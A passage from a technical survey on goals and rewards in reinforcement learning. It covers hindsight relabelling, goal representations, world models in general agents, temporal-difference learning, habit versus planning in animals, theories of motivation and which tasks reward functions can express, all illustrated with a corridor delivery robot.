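$$V^* = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

This gives a return of −1 for a goal one step away and about −3.4 for a goal four steps away. A robot that never arrives gets −10. The value thus depends only on the distance to the goal, and a robot that maximises its return takes the shortest route.

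Unlike an all-or-nothing goal condition, this reward favours speed, but it depends only on time. If the direct route scrapes the parcel along a wall, the robot will still take it, because the scrape doesn't lower the reward and a detour would, by adding at least one step.

### Learning from runs that missed

A reward that only distinguishes success from failure can make learning almost impossible. If the agent never reaches the goal by chance, every step earns −1, so the agent cannot tell a good move from a bad one.

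Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of bits. Every action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion rows, so an agent that explores at random will practically never see a reward other than −1. The usual remedy is to reward the agent for getting closer, for instance by counting the bits that still differ from the target. This works for bits, but a good measure of progress is often hard to write. The designers of one earlier brick-stacking robot had to balance five fairly complicated terms in its reward.

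Hindsight experience replay changes the goal but not the rule for assigning rewards. Suppose the corridor robot has the goal "cell 5" but wanders from cell 3 to cell 2 and then to cell 1. Both moves receive a reward of −1. The learning algorithm stores this run and a copy in which the goal is "cell 1". In the copy, the first move receives −1 and the second receives 0, so the robot learns something about how to reach cell 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player who shoots to the right of the net and can still learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

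The relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions lead to. It requires a learning algorithm that can use experience from behaviour other than its current policy, and software that, for any state the agent reaches, can easily find a goal that the state satisfies. This is simple when goals are positions, but it would be much harder for a goal like "the room is as tidy as its owner wants", because the robot could not tell whose standards its accidental result had met.

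In the bit-flipping task, a standard algorithm succeeded with up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelling succeeded with up to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach by hitting it, and lift a box. Relabelling made training possible on these tasks, and it worked better with the plain reward than with a reward for getting closer to the target. The policies also worked on a real arm. The lifting task needed help at first, so half of its training runs began with the box already in the gripper.

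### Describing a goal by its distances

A learned policy doesn't need a goal in a form that people can read, so designers can choose whatever form makes learning easiest. An image of the target state is convenient, but it contains shadows and other details irrelevant to the task.

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, propose describing a goal by its temporal distance from every state, which in a predictable environment is the smallest number of steps needed to reach it. In the corridor, cell 5 becomes the list (4, 3, 2, 1, 0), because it is four steps from cell 1, three from cell 2, and so on. Cell 2 becomes (1, 0, 1, 2, 3). A robot in cell 3 that has the first list can compare the entries for cells 2 and 4, which are 3 and 1, and go right because 1 is smaller.

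Park and colleagues prove that this list always contains enough information for an optimal policy. They also prove that irrelevant noise does not change the list, as long as no observation could come from two different underlying states. For example, two photographs of the same scene in different light would get the same list.

A list of distances includes knowledge of how the world works, which a planner would keep in its model, separate from a goal description such as "parcel in cell 5". If a crate blocked cell 4 and the robot had to use a side passage, that description would stay the same, but most of the distances would change and the list would be out of date.

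Most environments have too many states to list. In practice, a network learns one vector for the current state and another for the goal. Multiplying the two vectors gives an estimate of the value, which depends on the distance between the state and the goal. A separate policy then takes the goal's vector as its goal input.

Park and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn only from fixed recordings. The tasks include walking through mazes and moving cubes with a robot arm. On the 13 tasks that gave the agent measurements such as joint angles, the new representation had an average success rate of 41 per cent with one learning algorithm, compared with 34 per cent for the raw goal and at most 35 per cent for four other learned representations. It also had the best average with two other learning algorithms. Results varied by task. Success at moving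 two cubes rose from 35 to 60 per cent, while success at dribbling a ball fell from 47 to 31 per cent.

The other seven tasks used camera images. Dual representations did at least as well as the alternatives on five of them, but failed completely on two puzzles, where networks given raw images scored 22 and 65 per cent. The likely cause is that a network given two raw images can compare them directly, whereas a separate goal vector prevents this. When Park and colleagues made the network process the raw images separately, its scores on the puzzles also fell to zero.

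### Whether better goal descriptions help

These comparisons change both the information in the goal representation and the way the network learns it. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues separated the two in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They used OGBench mazes, where a computer can calculate exact distances from the map, so they could give an agent a perfect version of the dual representation and damage it by known amounts while keeping the learning algorithm the same.

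Using exact distances instead of learned ones made surprisingly little difference. Across nine comparisons, covering five mazes and two algorithms, the exact distances did better in two, the learned distances did better in one, and the other six showed no clear difference. Sakib and colleagues then added noise to the exact distances in a large maze for a simulated four-legged robot. In one condition, the noise kept nearby goals in the right order but roughly reversed the order of distant ones, and success fell by only about five or six points out of 100. None of the sixteen noisy versions did clearly worse than the exact distances.

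Finally, they replaced the distances with random numbers, so that each cell of the maze had its own fixed code that carried no information about where it was. With one algorithm, the success rates in the large maze were:

| Goal input | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned distances | 32.2 |
| Exact distances | 30.0 |
| Random code for each cell | 31.9 |

The success rate was 39.6 percentage points higher when the same kind of random code was attached to the robot's current state, to identify its location, instead of to its goal. A simpler version, which needs no map and expands the robot's coordinates into waves of different lengths, raised success from 32.2 to 83.9 per cent.

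The form of the goal still mattered somewhat. Without the extra position features, agents given the raw goal succeeded 15.7 per cent of the time, about half as often as agents given any of the three codes. With the features, agents given the learned distances had a success rate 12.9 percentage points higher than agents given the raw goal. Agents in this maze seem to benefit most from being able to tell one goal from another, rather than from knowing how far away each one is.

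This is a reason to be cautious about calling every goal input a description. A random code works more like a name that the network has learned to connect with a place. If a cell never appeared in training, its code would give the network no basis for working out where to go. A planner, by contrast, can interpret a goal condition that nobody has written before.

The result may not hold for other kinds of task. Sakib and colleagues tested their damaged codes only in mazes, while Park and colleagues reported one of their largest gains in moving cubes. Many of the estimates are also imprecise, so goal quality could still have a modest effect even in mazes.

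### Whether a goal-reaching policy contains a model

A classical planner has an explicit model of what its actions do. A goal-conditioned policy has no separate model, but it may still have had to learn the same information. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that Brooks's argument for doing without a model fails for any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

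By a world model they mean an estimate of every transition probability, which is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
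- It can pursue goals made of up to $n$ steps in order, such as "reach cell 3, then go right and arrive in cell 4", as well as goals that offer a choice between such sequences. Richens and colleagues write these goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.
- For every such goal, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as an ideal agent would.

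If all of this holds, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method relies on goals that force a choice. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so a robot that tries to go right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 only 80 per cent of the time. An investigator who does not know this figure gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can move left first, and then at most $r$ of ten attempts to go right from cell 3 must succeed, or it can move right first, and then more than $r$ of the ten must succeed. The robot's first move shows which option it has chosen.

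The investigator repeats this with different values of $r$. When $r$ is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is about 32 per cent, so an ideal robot chooses "more than 7". When $r$ is 8, the chance of at most eight successes is about 62 per cent, so it chooses "at most 8". The investigator infers from the switch at 8 out of 10 that the probability is about 0.8. A less capable robot may switch slightly too early or too late, so the error depends on δ. With $n$ = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.06.

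Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of random experience, and every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average, and the model improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The method may therefore not need such a strict assumption in practice, although this environment was very small.

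The theorem applies only to agents with a wide range of goals. An observer can't learn how slippery the floor is from a robot that always goes right, and Brooks's robots had too few goals to be counterexamples. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that only has to be good at reaching states in a single step. Even a general agent need not have an accurate model of rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the formula with the same $n$ and δ allows an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability.

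Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An investigator could recover 0.8 from the robot's policy whether the robot predicts the results of its moves or has only learned a good response to each goal. The theorem therefore concerns the information the agent must have, and leaves open how its motivation works.

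*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and cannot see the whole state, provided that δ is less than one half. The test goals in the proof are unusual because they have no deadline, so a robot can satisfy them by wandering at random until it happens to be in cell 3 and happens to go right. It only has to work out correctly which option is more likely, and needs no navigation skill after its opening move. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if agents also had to reach their goals quickly, as a delivery robot does.

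Another doubt is whether any realistic agent is good enough at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. This weakens the original theorem less than it might seem, because goals that involve counting attempts require memory, which Richens and colleagues allow their agents to use. But it supports the view that agents are usually better at some goals than others.

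Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Good performance on these goals guarantees an accurate estimate of the transition's probability, even if the agent performs badly on other goals. However, their procedure uses the true probability to decide whether the agent passes, so testers must already have measured how slippery cell 3 is before they can confirm that a robot knows it.

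## Reward and value as steering signals

A robot can also learn to deliver parcels without a goal description or a model of the corridor. It stores an estimate of each cell's value, corrects the estimates as it moves, and favours moves that have led to cells with higher estimates.

### Learning from prediction errors

A standard way to correct the estimates is *temporal-difference learning*. Every move involves four steps:

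1. The robot looks up its prediction, which is the stored value of the cell it is in.
2. It moves, and calculates the outcome by adding the reward it gets to the discounted value of the new cell.
3. It subtracts the prediction from the outcome. The difference is the prediction error.
4. It updates the old cell's value by adding a fraction of the error. This fraction is the learning rate, written α.

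In symbols, with $V$ for the stored values and $\delta_t$ for the error,

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t), \qquad V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

Suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, every value starts at 0, and the robot goes straight from cell 3 through cell 4 to cell 5. Its first move earns no reward and takes it to cell 4, which has a value of 0, so the error is 0. Its second move earns a reward of 1. The run ends in cell 5, so there is no later value to add, and the error is 1 − 0 = 1. The update adds half of this error to the value of cell 4, which becomes 0.5.

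On the second pass, the move from cell 3 to cell 4 still gives no reward, but cell 4 now has a value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of cell 3 rises to 0.225. The move into cell 5 has an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the value of cell 4 to 0.75.

| Pass | Error on leaving cell 3 | New value of cell 3 | Error on leaving cell 4 | New value of cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
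| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.890 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The values approach 0.9 and 1, which are correct for a robot that always goes right. The reward's effect spreads back only one cell per pass, so in a 100-cell corridor the first cell would have no value until the 99th pass.

The robot learns from the difference between successive predictions, so it can start learning before it knows the final result. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, illustrates this with a weather forecast. If on Monday a forecaster gives Saturday a 90 per cent chance of rain, and on Tuesday a 60 per cent chance, the forecaster can lower Monday's estimate straight away instead of waiting for Saturday. Sutton argued that such methods converge faster, predict better, and need less storage and less computing at any one time than methods that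 wait for the outcome. The best-known early example is Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which corrected its evaluation of each position using its evaluation of the next.

Something similar seems to happen in brains. As Haas recounts, researchers found in the mid-1990s that temporal-difference learning closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons. These neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a light or sound reliably comes before the reward, the burst follows that cue instead, and firing drops below its normal rate if the reward then fails to arrive. But when a reward comes early, the simplest version of the theory predicts a drop at the time the reward usually comes, and the neurons don't show one.

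### When the drop moves

To choose a move without a model, the robot needs a value for each move in each cell. Suppose it has explored the corridor thoroughly and learned these values, and that in cell 3 they are 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left. It always makes the move with the higher value. When it updates a value, it treats the cell it has just entered as worth the higher of that cell's two values.

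An engineer now moves the drop from cell 5 to cell 1. The robot goes right twice, reaches cell 5 and gets nothing. The error is −1, so the value of going right from cell 4 falls from 1 to 0.5. When the robot returns to cell 3, the value of going right from there is still 0.9, because it changes only when the robot makes that move again, so the robot goes right. It moves back and forth in the middle of the corridor while small negative errors reduce the old values. It first goes left from cell 3 on its eleventh move and delivers the parcel on its 22nd. The next delivery takes four moves, and the one after that takes the minimum of two.

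A planner that is told about the new drop delivers the parcel in two moves at the first attempt. Without that information, it makes the same wasted trip to cell 5. Telling the first robot would make no difference. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain that a stored value is a total of expected future rewards, with no record of its parts. The robot therefore cannot remove from its 0.9 the part that came from cell 5, and has to experience the new errors for itself.

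### Habits and goals in rats

Psychologists use a similar change to find out whether an animal is acting on a goal or out of habit. In a devaluation test, rats first learn to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the food unattractive, for instance by injecting the rats with lithium chloride after they eat, which makes them ill. When the experimenter returns the lever, pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rats cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If they press less than rats that still like the food, they must have combined the knowledge that pressing brings food with the knowledge that the food is now bad.

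The result depends on the amount of training. In a 1982 experiment by Adams, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses acted like the planner and pressed much less after the food lost its appeal. Rats that had made 500 acted like the robot with stored values and pressed almost as much as before.

Damage to different brain regions can produce either pattern. Drummond and Niv describe studies in which damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, made heavily trained rats sensitive to devaluation again. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, made moderately trained rats insensitive to it. This is fairly strong evidence for two systems, since a single system weakened by damage would not explain both results.

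An animal can switch between habit and planning within seconds. In another experiment that Drummond and Niv describe, hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. In tests on a full stomach, the rats still pressed the lever but often didn't pull the chain. In Drummond and Niv's explanation, each system estimates an action's value and how certain that estimate is, and the system with the more certain estimate controls the action. Planning becomes less reliable as the number of steps to the outcome grows, so habit controls the lever press, which is two steps from the food, and planning controls the chain pull.

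It is less clear that habits depend on stored values. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues suggest that habits may be direct links between a situation and a response, with no value attached, and that learning from stored values and planning with a model both belong to a single goal-directed system. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is not responding to the food's current worth, but it could be acting on either a stored value or a direct link.

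### How an actor and a critic divide the work

An artificial agent can also store its behaviour separately from its values. In an actor-critic system, the critic stores a value for each state, and the actor stores how strongly it favours each action in that state. After every move, the critic calculates the prediction error, which is used to correct the critic's estimate and adjust the actor. A positive error makes the actor's last action more likely, and a negative error makes it less likely.

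Suppose the corridor robot works like this and starts out equally likely to go left or right. Its first delivery produces an error of 1 on the move from cell 4 to cell 5, so the actor becomes more likely to go right from cell 4. On the second pass, moving from cell 3 to cell 4 earns no reward, but the error is 0.45, so the actor also becomes more likely to go right from cell 3. If the robot then moved back from cell 4 to cell 3, the error would be 0.9 × 0.225 − 0.5, or about −0.30, and the actor would become less likely to go left from cell 4.

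The critic therefore turns a rare reward into feedback on almost every move. The actor receives only the errors, not the reward itself, and after training it can work without the critic. The robot then resembles Miller and colleagues' idea of a habit, because it goes right in cell 3 without using the values that helped train it.

Some neuroscientists think the brain has a similar division, with the critic in the lower part of the striatum, the actor in the upper part, and dopamine carrying the error to both. The anatomy fits reasonably well, but the idea is still a hypothesis.

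### One number for unlike options

Because value is a single number, or *scalar*, an agent can compare unrelated options without a rule about which matters more. Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 3, two moves from either end, and has to choose between delivering its parcel, which has a value of 0.9, and recharging. If the battery is half full and recharging earns a reward of 0.6, going to the charger has a value of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the robot delivers first. If the battery is nearly empty and the reward rises to 1.2, the value is 1.08, so the robot recharges first.

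Someone or something still has to set the relative values of the rewards. If the designer made a delivery worth 100, the robot would run its battery flat every day. Rolls argues in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* that animals face the same constraint. Rewards such as food and water must have values in a similar range so that each is chosen at least sometimes, since an animal that always chose food would die of thirst. In Rolls's account, genes specify the basic rewards, while signals such as hunger adjust their strength from moment to moment.

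The idea that brains use such a number is central to neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices. Economists have traditionally assumed only that people choose *as if* they were maximising some value. According to Haas, neuroeconomists hold that the brain actually assigns values to options, and that these values serve as a common currency for comparing them. In a typical experiment, people choose between tasks that differ in difficulty and pay. Researchers infer from these choices how much each offer is worth to the person, then look for brain activity that rises and falls with that worth.

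Such experiments have found that people value a payment less as the task attached to it gets harder, which lets researchers express the cost of mental effort in money. Haas also cites evidence that the brain represents this cost in the same areas that represent other kinds of value. The case that this common currency is an actual number in the brain depends on the second finding, because consistent choices between money and effort would fit the older *as if* view equally well.

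### Feelings in place of a common currency

In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, the psychologist Amitai Shenhav doubts that behaviour needs a separate value signal of this kind and proposes that affect is the only form of value that drives motivated behaviour. Affect here means feeling in a broad sense. It varies in pleasantness and intensity and includes nearly neutral states, such as being moderately pleased with lunch.

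According to the hypothesis, people constantly have in mind various states they might end up in, each with a feeling attached. Every available action makes some of these states more likely and others less so. Behaviour follows the resulting gradient, towards states that would feel better and away from ones that would feel worse. States that seem more vivid or probable have more influence.

Shenhav gives the example of a person writing a grant application, who may be thinking about the satisfaction of submitting it, the misery of missing the deadline, a growing hunger and an unread email. The person keeps writing while the feelings about the deadline are strongest, and stops for lunch when hunger becomes stronger. Shenhav regards goals as a pattern that emerges from these shifting feelings, so no part of the mind has to hold "submit the application" as a goal.

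Shenhav mainly argues that other theories do not explain where goals come from. In a laboratory the experimenter sets the goal, so a model only has to explain how people pursue it. Outside the laboratory, a theory also has to explain why a person works on a grant instead of going to the gym. One answer is that people add up the expected rewards of every possible goal on a common scale, but how rewarding something is depends partly on the goal a person already has. Shenhav thinks feelings avoid this problem because they can influence different actions in parallel, so a person can drink coffee during a conversation without first comparing the value of the two.

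The evidence so far is suggestive. Shenhav cites experiments in which people's feelings predicted their choices better than the objective size of the rewards did. But supporters of the common-currency view also expect choices to follow subjective worth, and feelings may simply be a good measure of it. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* reports that the brain circuits that predicted people's behaviour also predicted their feelings, and calls this consistent with affect-based theories. The result is equally consistent with the study's own model, in which people maximise their rate of reward.

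*The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) describes newer results from a talk Shenhav gave in March 2026. Shenhav's student asked people to list their goals for the next day and how they would feel about the results of completing or failing to complete each one. How bad they would feel if they didn't do something was a better predictor of what they pursued than how good they would feel if they did. This finding is relevant to models that treat motivation as the pursuit of rewards, although a value model could assign negative value to not acting.

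At the talk, Rosa Cao asked whether a reinforcement learning researcher could accept all of this and just say that the goal is to maximise affect. Shenhav partly agreed, but replied that standard reinforcement learning requires values for every possible action in advance, whereas his account requires only the few outcomes that a person has in mind at the time. He compared this to the controllers in self-driving cars, which predict a short way ahead, choose an action and predict again. His account does differ from the robot with stored values, but it differs much less from a planner that scores a few predicted states.

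Shenhav's position on common currency is also unclear. He writes that the brain might combine feelings into one measure but does not need to, while Hadi reports him as saying that different values share a single code. If they do, that code could serve as a common currency made of feelings.

The hypothesis doesn't cover habits, because Shenhav excludes them from motivated behaviour. The rats that kept pressing after 500 rewarded presses are therefore not a counterexample. The rats that stopped after 100 fit the hypothesis well, since thinking of the food would now remind them of feeling ill.

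### Goals with several parts

The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly also rejects the idea that a single reward number can explain motivation, but he gives goals a much larger role. O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, argues that most reward models give an agent one overriding aim, to collect as much reward as possible, and so leave out the variety of human motives and the way people become absorbed in one pursuit. He proposes that an active goal is a pattern of brain activity with three parts:

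- The outcome, such as food, water or company, which ties the goal to a biological need. The orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, keeps track of it.
- The plan, which specifies how to act in order to get the outcome. This depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.
- The overall utility, which weighs the outcome against the effort and other costs of the plan. This depends on the anterior cingulate cortex.

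O'Reilly thinks a bare number is not enough, because the parts of a goal have to fit each other. To a rat that is equally hungry and thirsty, food and water might have the same value, but they call for different plans. O'Reilly and his colleagues built a simulated rat called Emery that forages in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables at different locations. On each run it has two needs, such as thirst and a lack of vitamins. The parts of its goal system influence each other until they settle on one target, which Emery keeps while it moves. The simulation shows that such a system can work, but not that real brains work that way.

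Brain evidence gives some support to the division. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex makes it harder for animals to adapt when an outcome suddenly changes. Recordings from monkeys show that the three areas differ in what they represent, but the difference appears only in the activity of whole groups of neurons. Individual neurons in every area respond to all three factors, so the division is less clear than the list suggests.

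O'Reilly's more distinctive claim is that people value things differently before and after they commit to a goal. While choosing, they weigh costs and benefits carefully. Once they have chosen, progress towards the goal matters most to them, and they may neglect other needs. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that each bit of progress releases dopamine, which would explain why people find it so hard to stop playing solitaire. The same shift would explain procrastination. Doing a tax return looks unattractive beside the alternatives, but people who finally start often find it isn't so bad.

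O'Reilly and colleagues also argue that reasoning backwards from a goal to the actions that would achieve it takes less computation than predicting the results of every possible series of actions.

Much of the evidence for the two phases comes from everyday experience, which O'Reilly and colleagues describe as anecdotal. O'Reilly also cites experimental studies by Heckhausen and Gollwitzer that found differences between people who were choosing a goal and people who were pursuing one. He also notes that getting patients to resume simple goal-directed activities is an effective part of treating depression. However, some people prefer to do the harder task first, which O'Reilly attributes to a wish to be rid of the dread.

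A reward theorist could reply that the value of an action may depend on the current goal as well as the situation. The goal-conditioned robots that learn to reach any cell already work this way, since going right from cell 3 has a high value when the goal is cell 5 and a low one when it is cell 2. Such a model could assign a higher value to progress after the agent commits to a goal. It would still need an account of how the agent selects its goals, and O'Reilly leaves open how far researchers could extend existing reward models to cover this.

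The disagreement with Shenhav is harder to settle by watching what people do. Suppose someone keeps playing a game that has stopped being fun. O'Reilly would attribute this to an active goal, and Shenhav to the unpleasant thought of stopping. But O'Reilly also says that giving up a goal feels bad, so both theories predict that the person will keep playing. A clearer test would be whether people persist when neither finishing nor stopping would change how they feel. Shenhav's theory predicts that they will move on to something else unless the activity has become a habit.

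## What goals and rewards can each express

O'Reilly doubts that reward alone can account for human motives. Designers of artificial agents face a similar mathematical question about whether there are tasks that no reward can express. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis implies that there are none, since it equates every goal with maximising reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the hypothesis among the assumptions their field tends to take for granted, though they admit that "dogma" is a harsh word for such a productive idea.

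What goals and rewards can each express depends on what counts as a task and on what the reward can take into account. Most known limits apply to *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state and action.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

One way to define a task is to say which policies are acceptable. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a *set of acceptable policies* as any non-empty set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A reward function expresses the set if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. Abel and colleagues prove that in some environments there are sets that no Markov reward function expresses.

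A small case shows why. A robot faces a light that alternates between red and blue, starting with red. At each step it presses a left or a right button, which has no effect on the light. The designer wants it to press the same button for both colours and doesn't mind which. (The case in the published proof is the mirror image, where the robot has to use a different action in each state.)

There are four policies. "Left, left" and "right, right" are acceptable, while "left, right" and "right, left" are not. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every red light is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26. A reward of 1 at every blue light comes one step later each time, so it is worth about 4.74. If $a$ and $b$ are the rewards for pressing left and right at red, and $c$ and $d$ are the rewards for pressing left and right at blue, the values are:

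| Policy (red, blue) | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 5.26*a* + 4.74*c* | Yes |
| Right, right | 5.26*b* + 4.74*d* | Yes |
| Left, right | 5.26*a* + 4.74*d* | No |
| Right, left | 5.26*b* + 4.74*c* | No |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to 5.26(*a* + *b*) + 4.74(*c* + *d*), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher. No choice of the four rewards can therefore express the task, even if the two acceptable policies are allowed to differ in value.

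If "left, left" and "right, right" are both optimal, then either button is optimal at either colour, so policies that press a different button at each colour are optimal too. This is true for any discount factor, and even if the buttons affect the light.

Despite this limit, a Markov reward can make any single policy of this kind optimal, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. For instance, it can give the agent 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy would take. The designer can therefore easily get "left, left". But a Markov reward cannot express "either will do, but don't mix them", which matters if the designer wants to leave the choice to the robot.

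Tasks that no reward can express are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could express fewer of the sets when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Finally, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate before writing the reward.

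### Memory and temporal logic

Specifying a target state does not solve the light problem. The only states are "red" and "blue", and the light reaches both whatever the robot presses, so all four policies meet the target "the light is blue". Neither state records which button the robot pressed last. A target state and a Markov reward both fail because the task is about how two steps relate to each other.

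Memory solves this problem if the state also records the last button pressed and the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever it presses that button again. The policies "left, left" and "right, right" then earn nothing for the first press and 1 for every later press, which is worth 9, while the other two policies earn 0. If the state records the last two presses, a description can also require that they match, which a planner can check.

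*Linear temporal logic* lets a designer describe a whole run without adding anything to the state. A formula starts from statements about single steps, such as "the robot presses left". It joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and with four operators for time: next, always (□), eventually (◇) and until. Every run makes the formula either true or false, and a policy's score is the probability that its run makes the formula true. The task with the light becomes

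$$\Box\,\text{left} \;\lor\; \Box\,\text{right},$$

which means "always left, or always right". The corridor task of visiting the charger and then delivering the parcel becomes

$$\Diamond\,(\text{at charger} \,\land\, \Diamond\,\text{parcel delivered}).$$

The agent may still need a memory of its own. The corridor robot starts in cell 3, so it has to go left from there to reach the charger and right on the way back. A policy that depends only on the cell number cannot do both, however well the designer has described the task.

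### Five conditions on a goal

Instead of collecting tasks that rewards cannot express, Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals they can. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because the world is partly random, the preference also has to rank lotteries, which give each history a probability. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

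- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good. It cannot leave them uncompared. This excludes anyone who thinks that happiness and justice, for example, have no common measure.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that no reward fits all three comparisons, because the differences in reward around the circle must add up to zero. Pooled judgements can form such a circle even if every person who contributed was consistent.
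- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A rule that no number of deliveries justifies any risk of injury breaks this condition. One delivery is worse than a thousand, but it is better than a thousand with even a tiny chance of injury, so there is no break-even point.

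Ordinary engineering requirements can break independence too. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible, but with no more than half a collision a day on average. The fast route gives three deliveries and one collision a day, which exceeds the limit, so the slow route is better, with one delivery and no collisions. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and stays at the charger if it lands heads. Using the fast route on the other days gives an average of 1.5 deliveries and half a collision a day, which is within the limit and beats the slow route's average of half a delivery. The same coin toss applies to both routes, yet it reverses the preference between them.

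If a goal meets all four conditions, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly. The designer can then express the goal by giving the agent a reward after every step equal to the increase in the utility of its history so far. But that reward may depend on everything the agent has done, so an agent or observer with limited memory might be unable to calculate it.

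A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. If $t$ is a single step and $t \cdot A$ means A with that step added at the front, the condition amounts to

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

Here γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can vary from step to step. In words, adding the same first step to two futures can shrink or erase the difference between them, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with such a discount can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

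The task with the light breaks the fifth condition. Pressing left at blue is better than pressing right if the agent pressed left at red, but worse if it pressed right at red. A first step that can only shrink or erase the difference between two options cannot reverse which one is better. Recording the last button removes the conflict, because "blue after left" and "blue after right" are then different observations.

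This specifies when the hypothesis holds, but leaves open whether goals that break the conditions are reasonable. A circular preference in one person looks like a mistake, while a limit on collisions seems reasonable. Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that people's choices often violate such conditions, and answer that how people pursue a goal is distinct from the goal itself. This seems fair, but a designer who infers goals from people's choices has only those choices to work with. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not want the field to abandon reward, but they think designers should know what they lose when they express a goal as a reward.

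### No single best language

There are many alternatives to Markov rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective. For every pair, they determine whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. Five of the 17 can each express a ranking that the other four cannot:

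| Form of objective | How it scores a policy |
|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a run makes the formula true |
| Limit average reward | The average reward per step in the very long run |
| Reward machine | The expected discounted sum of rewards that can depend on a limited memory |
| Regularised reward | The expected discounted sum, adjusted for how the policy spreads its probability over the actions |
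| Outer nonlinear reward | Any chosen function of the expected discounted sum |

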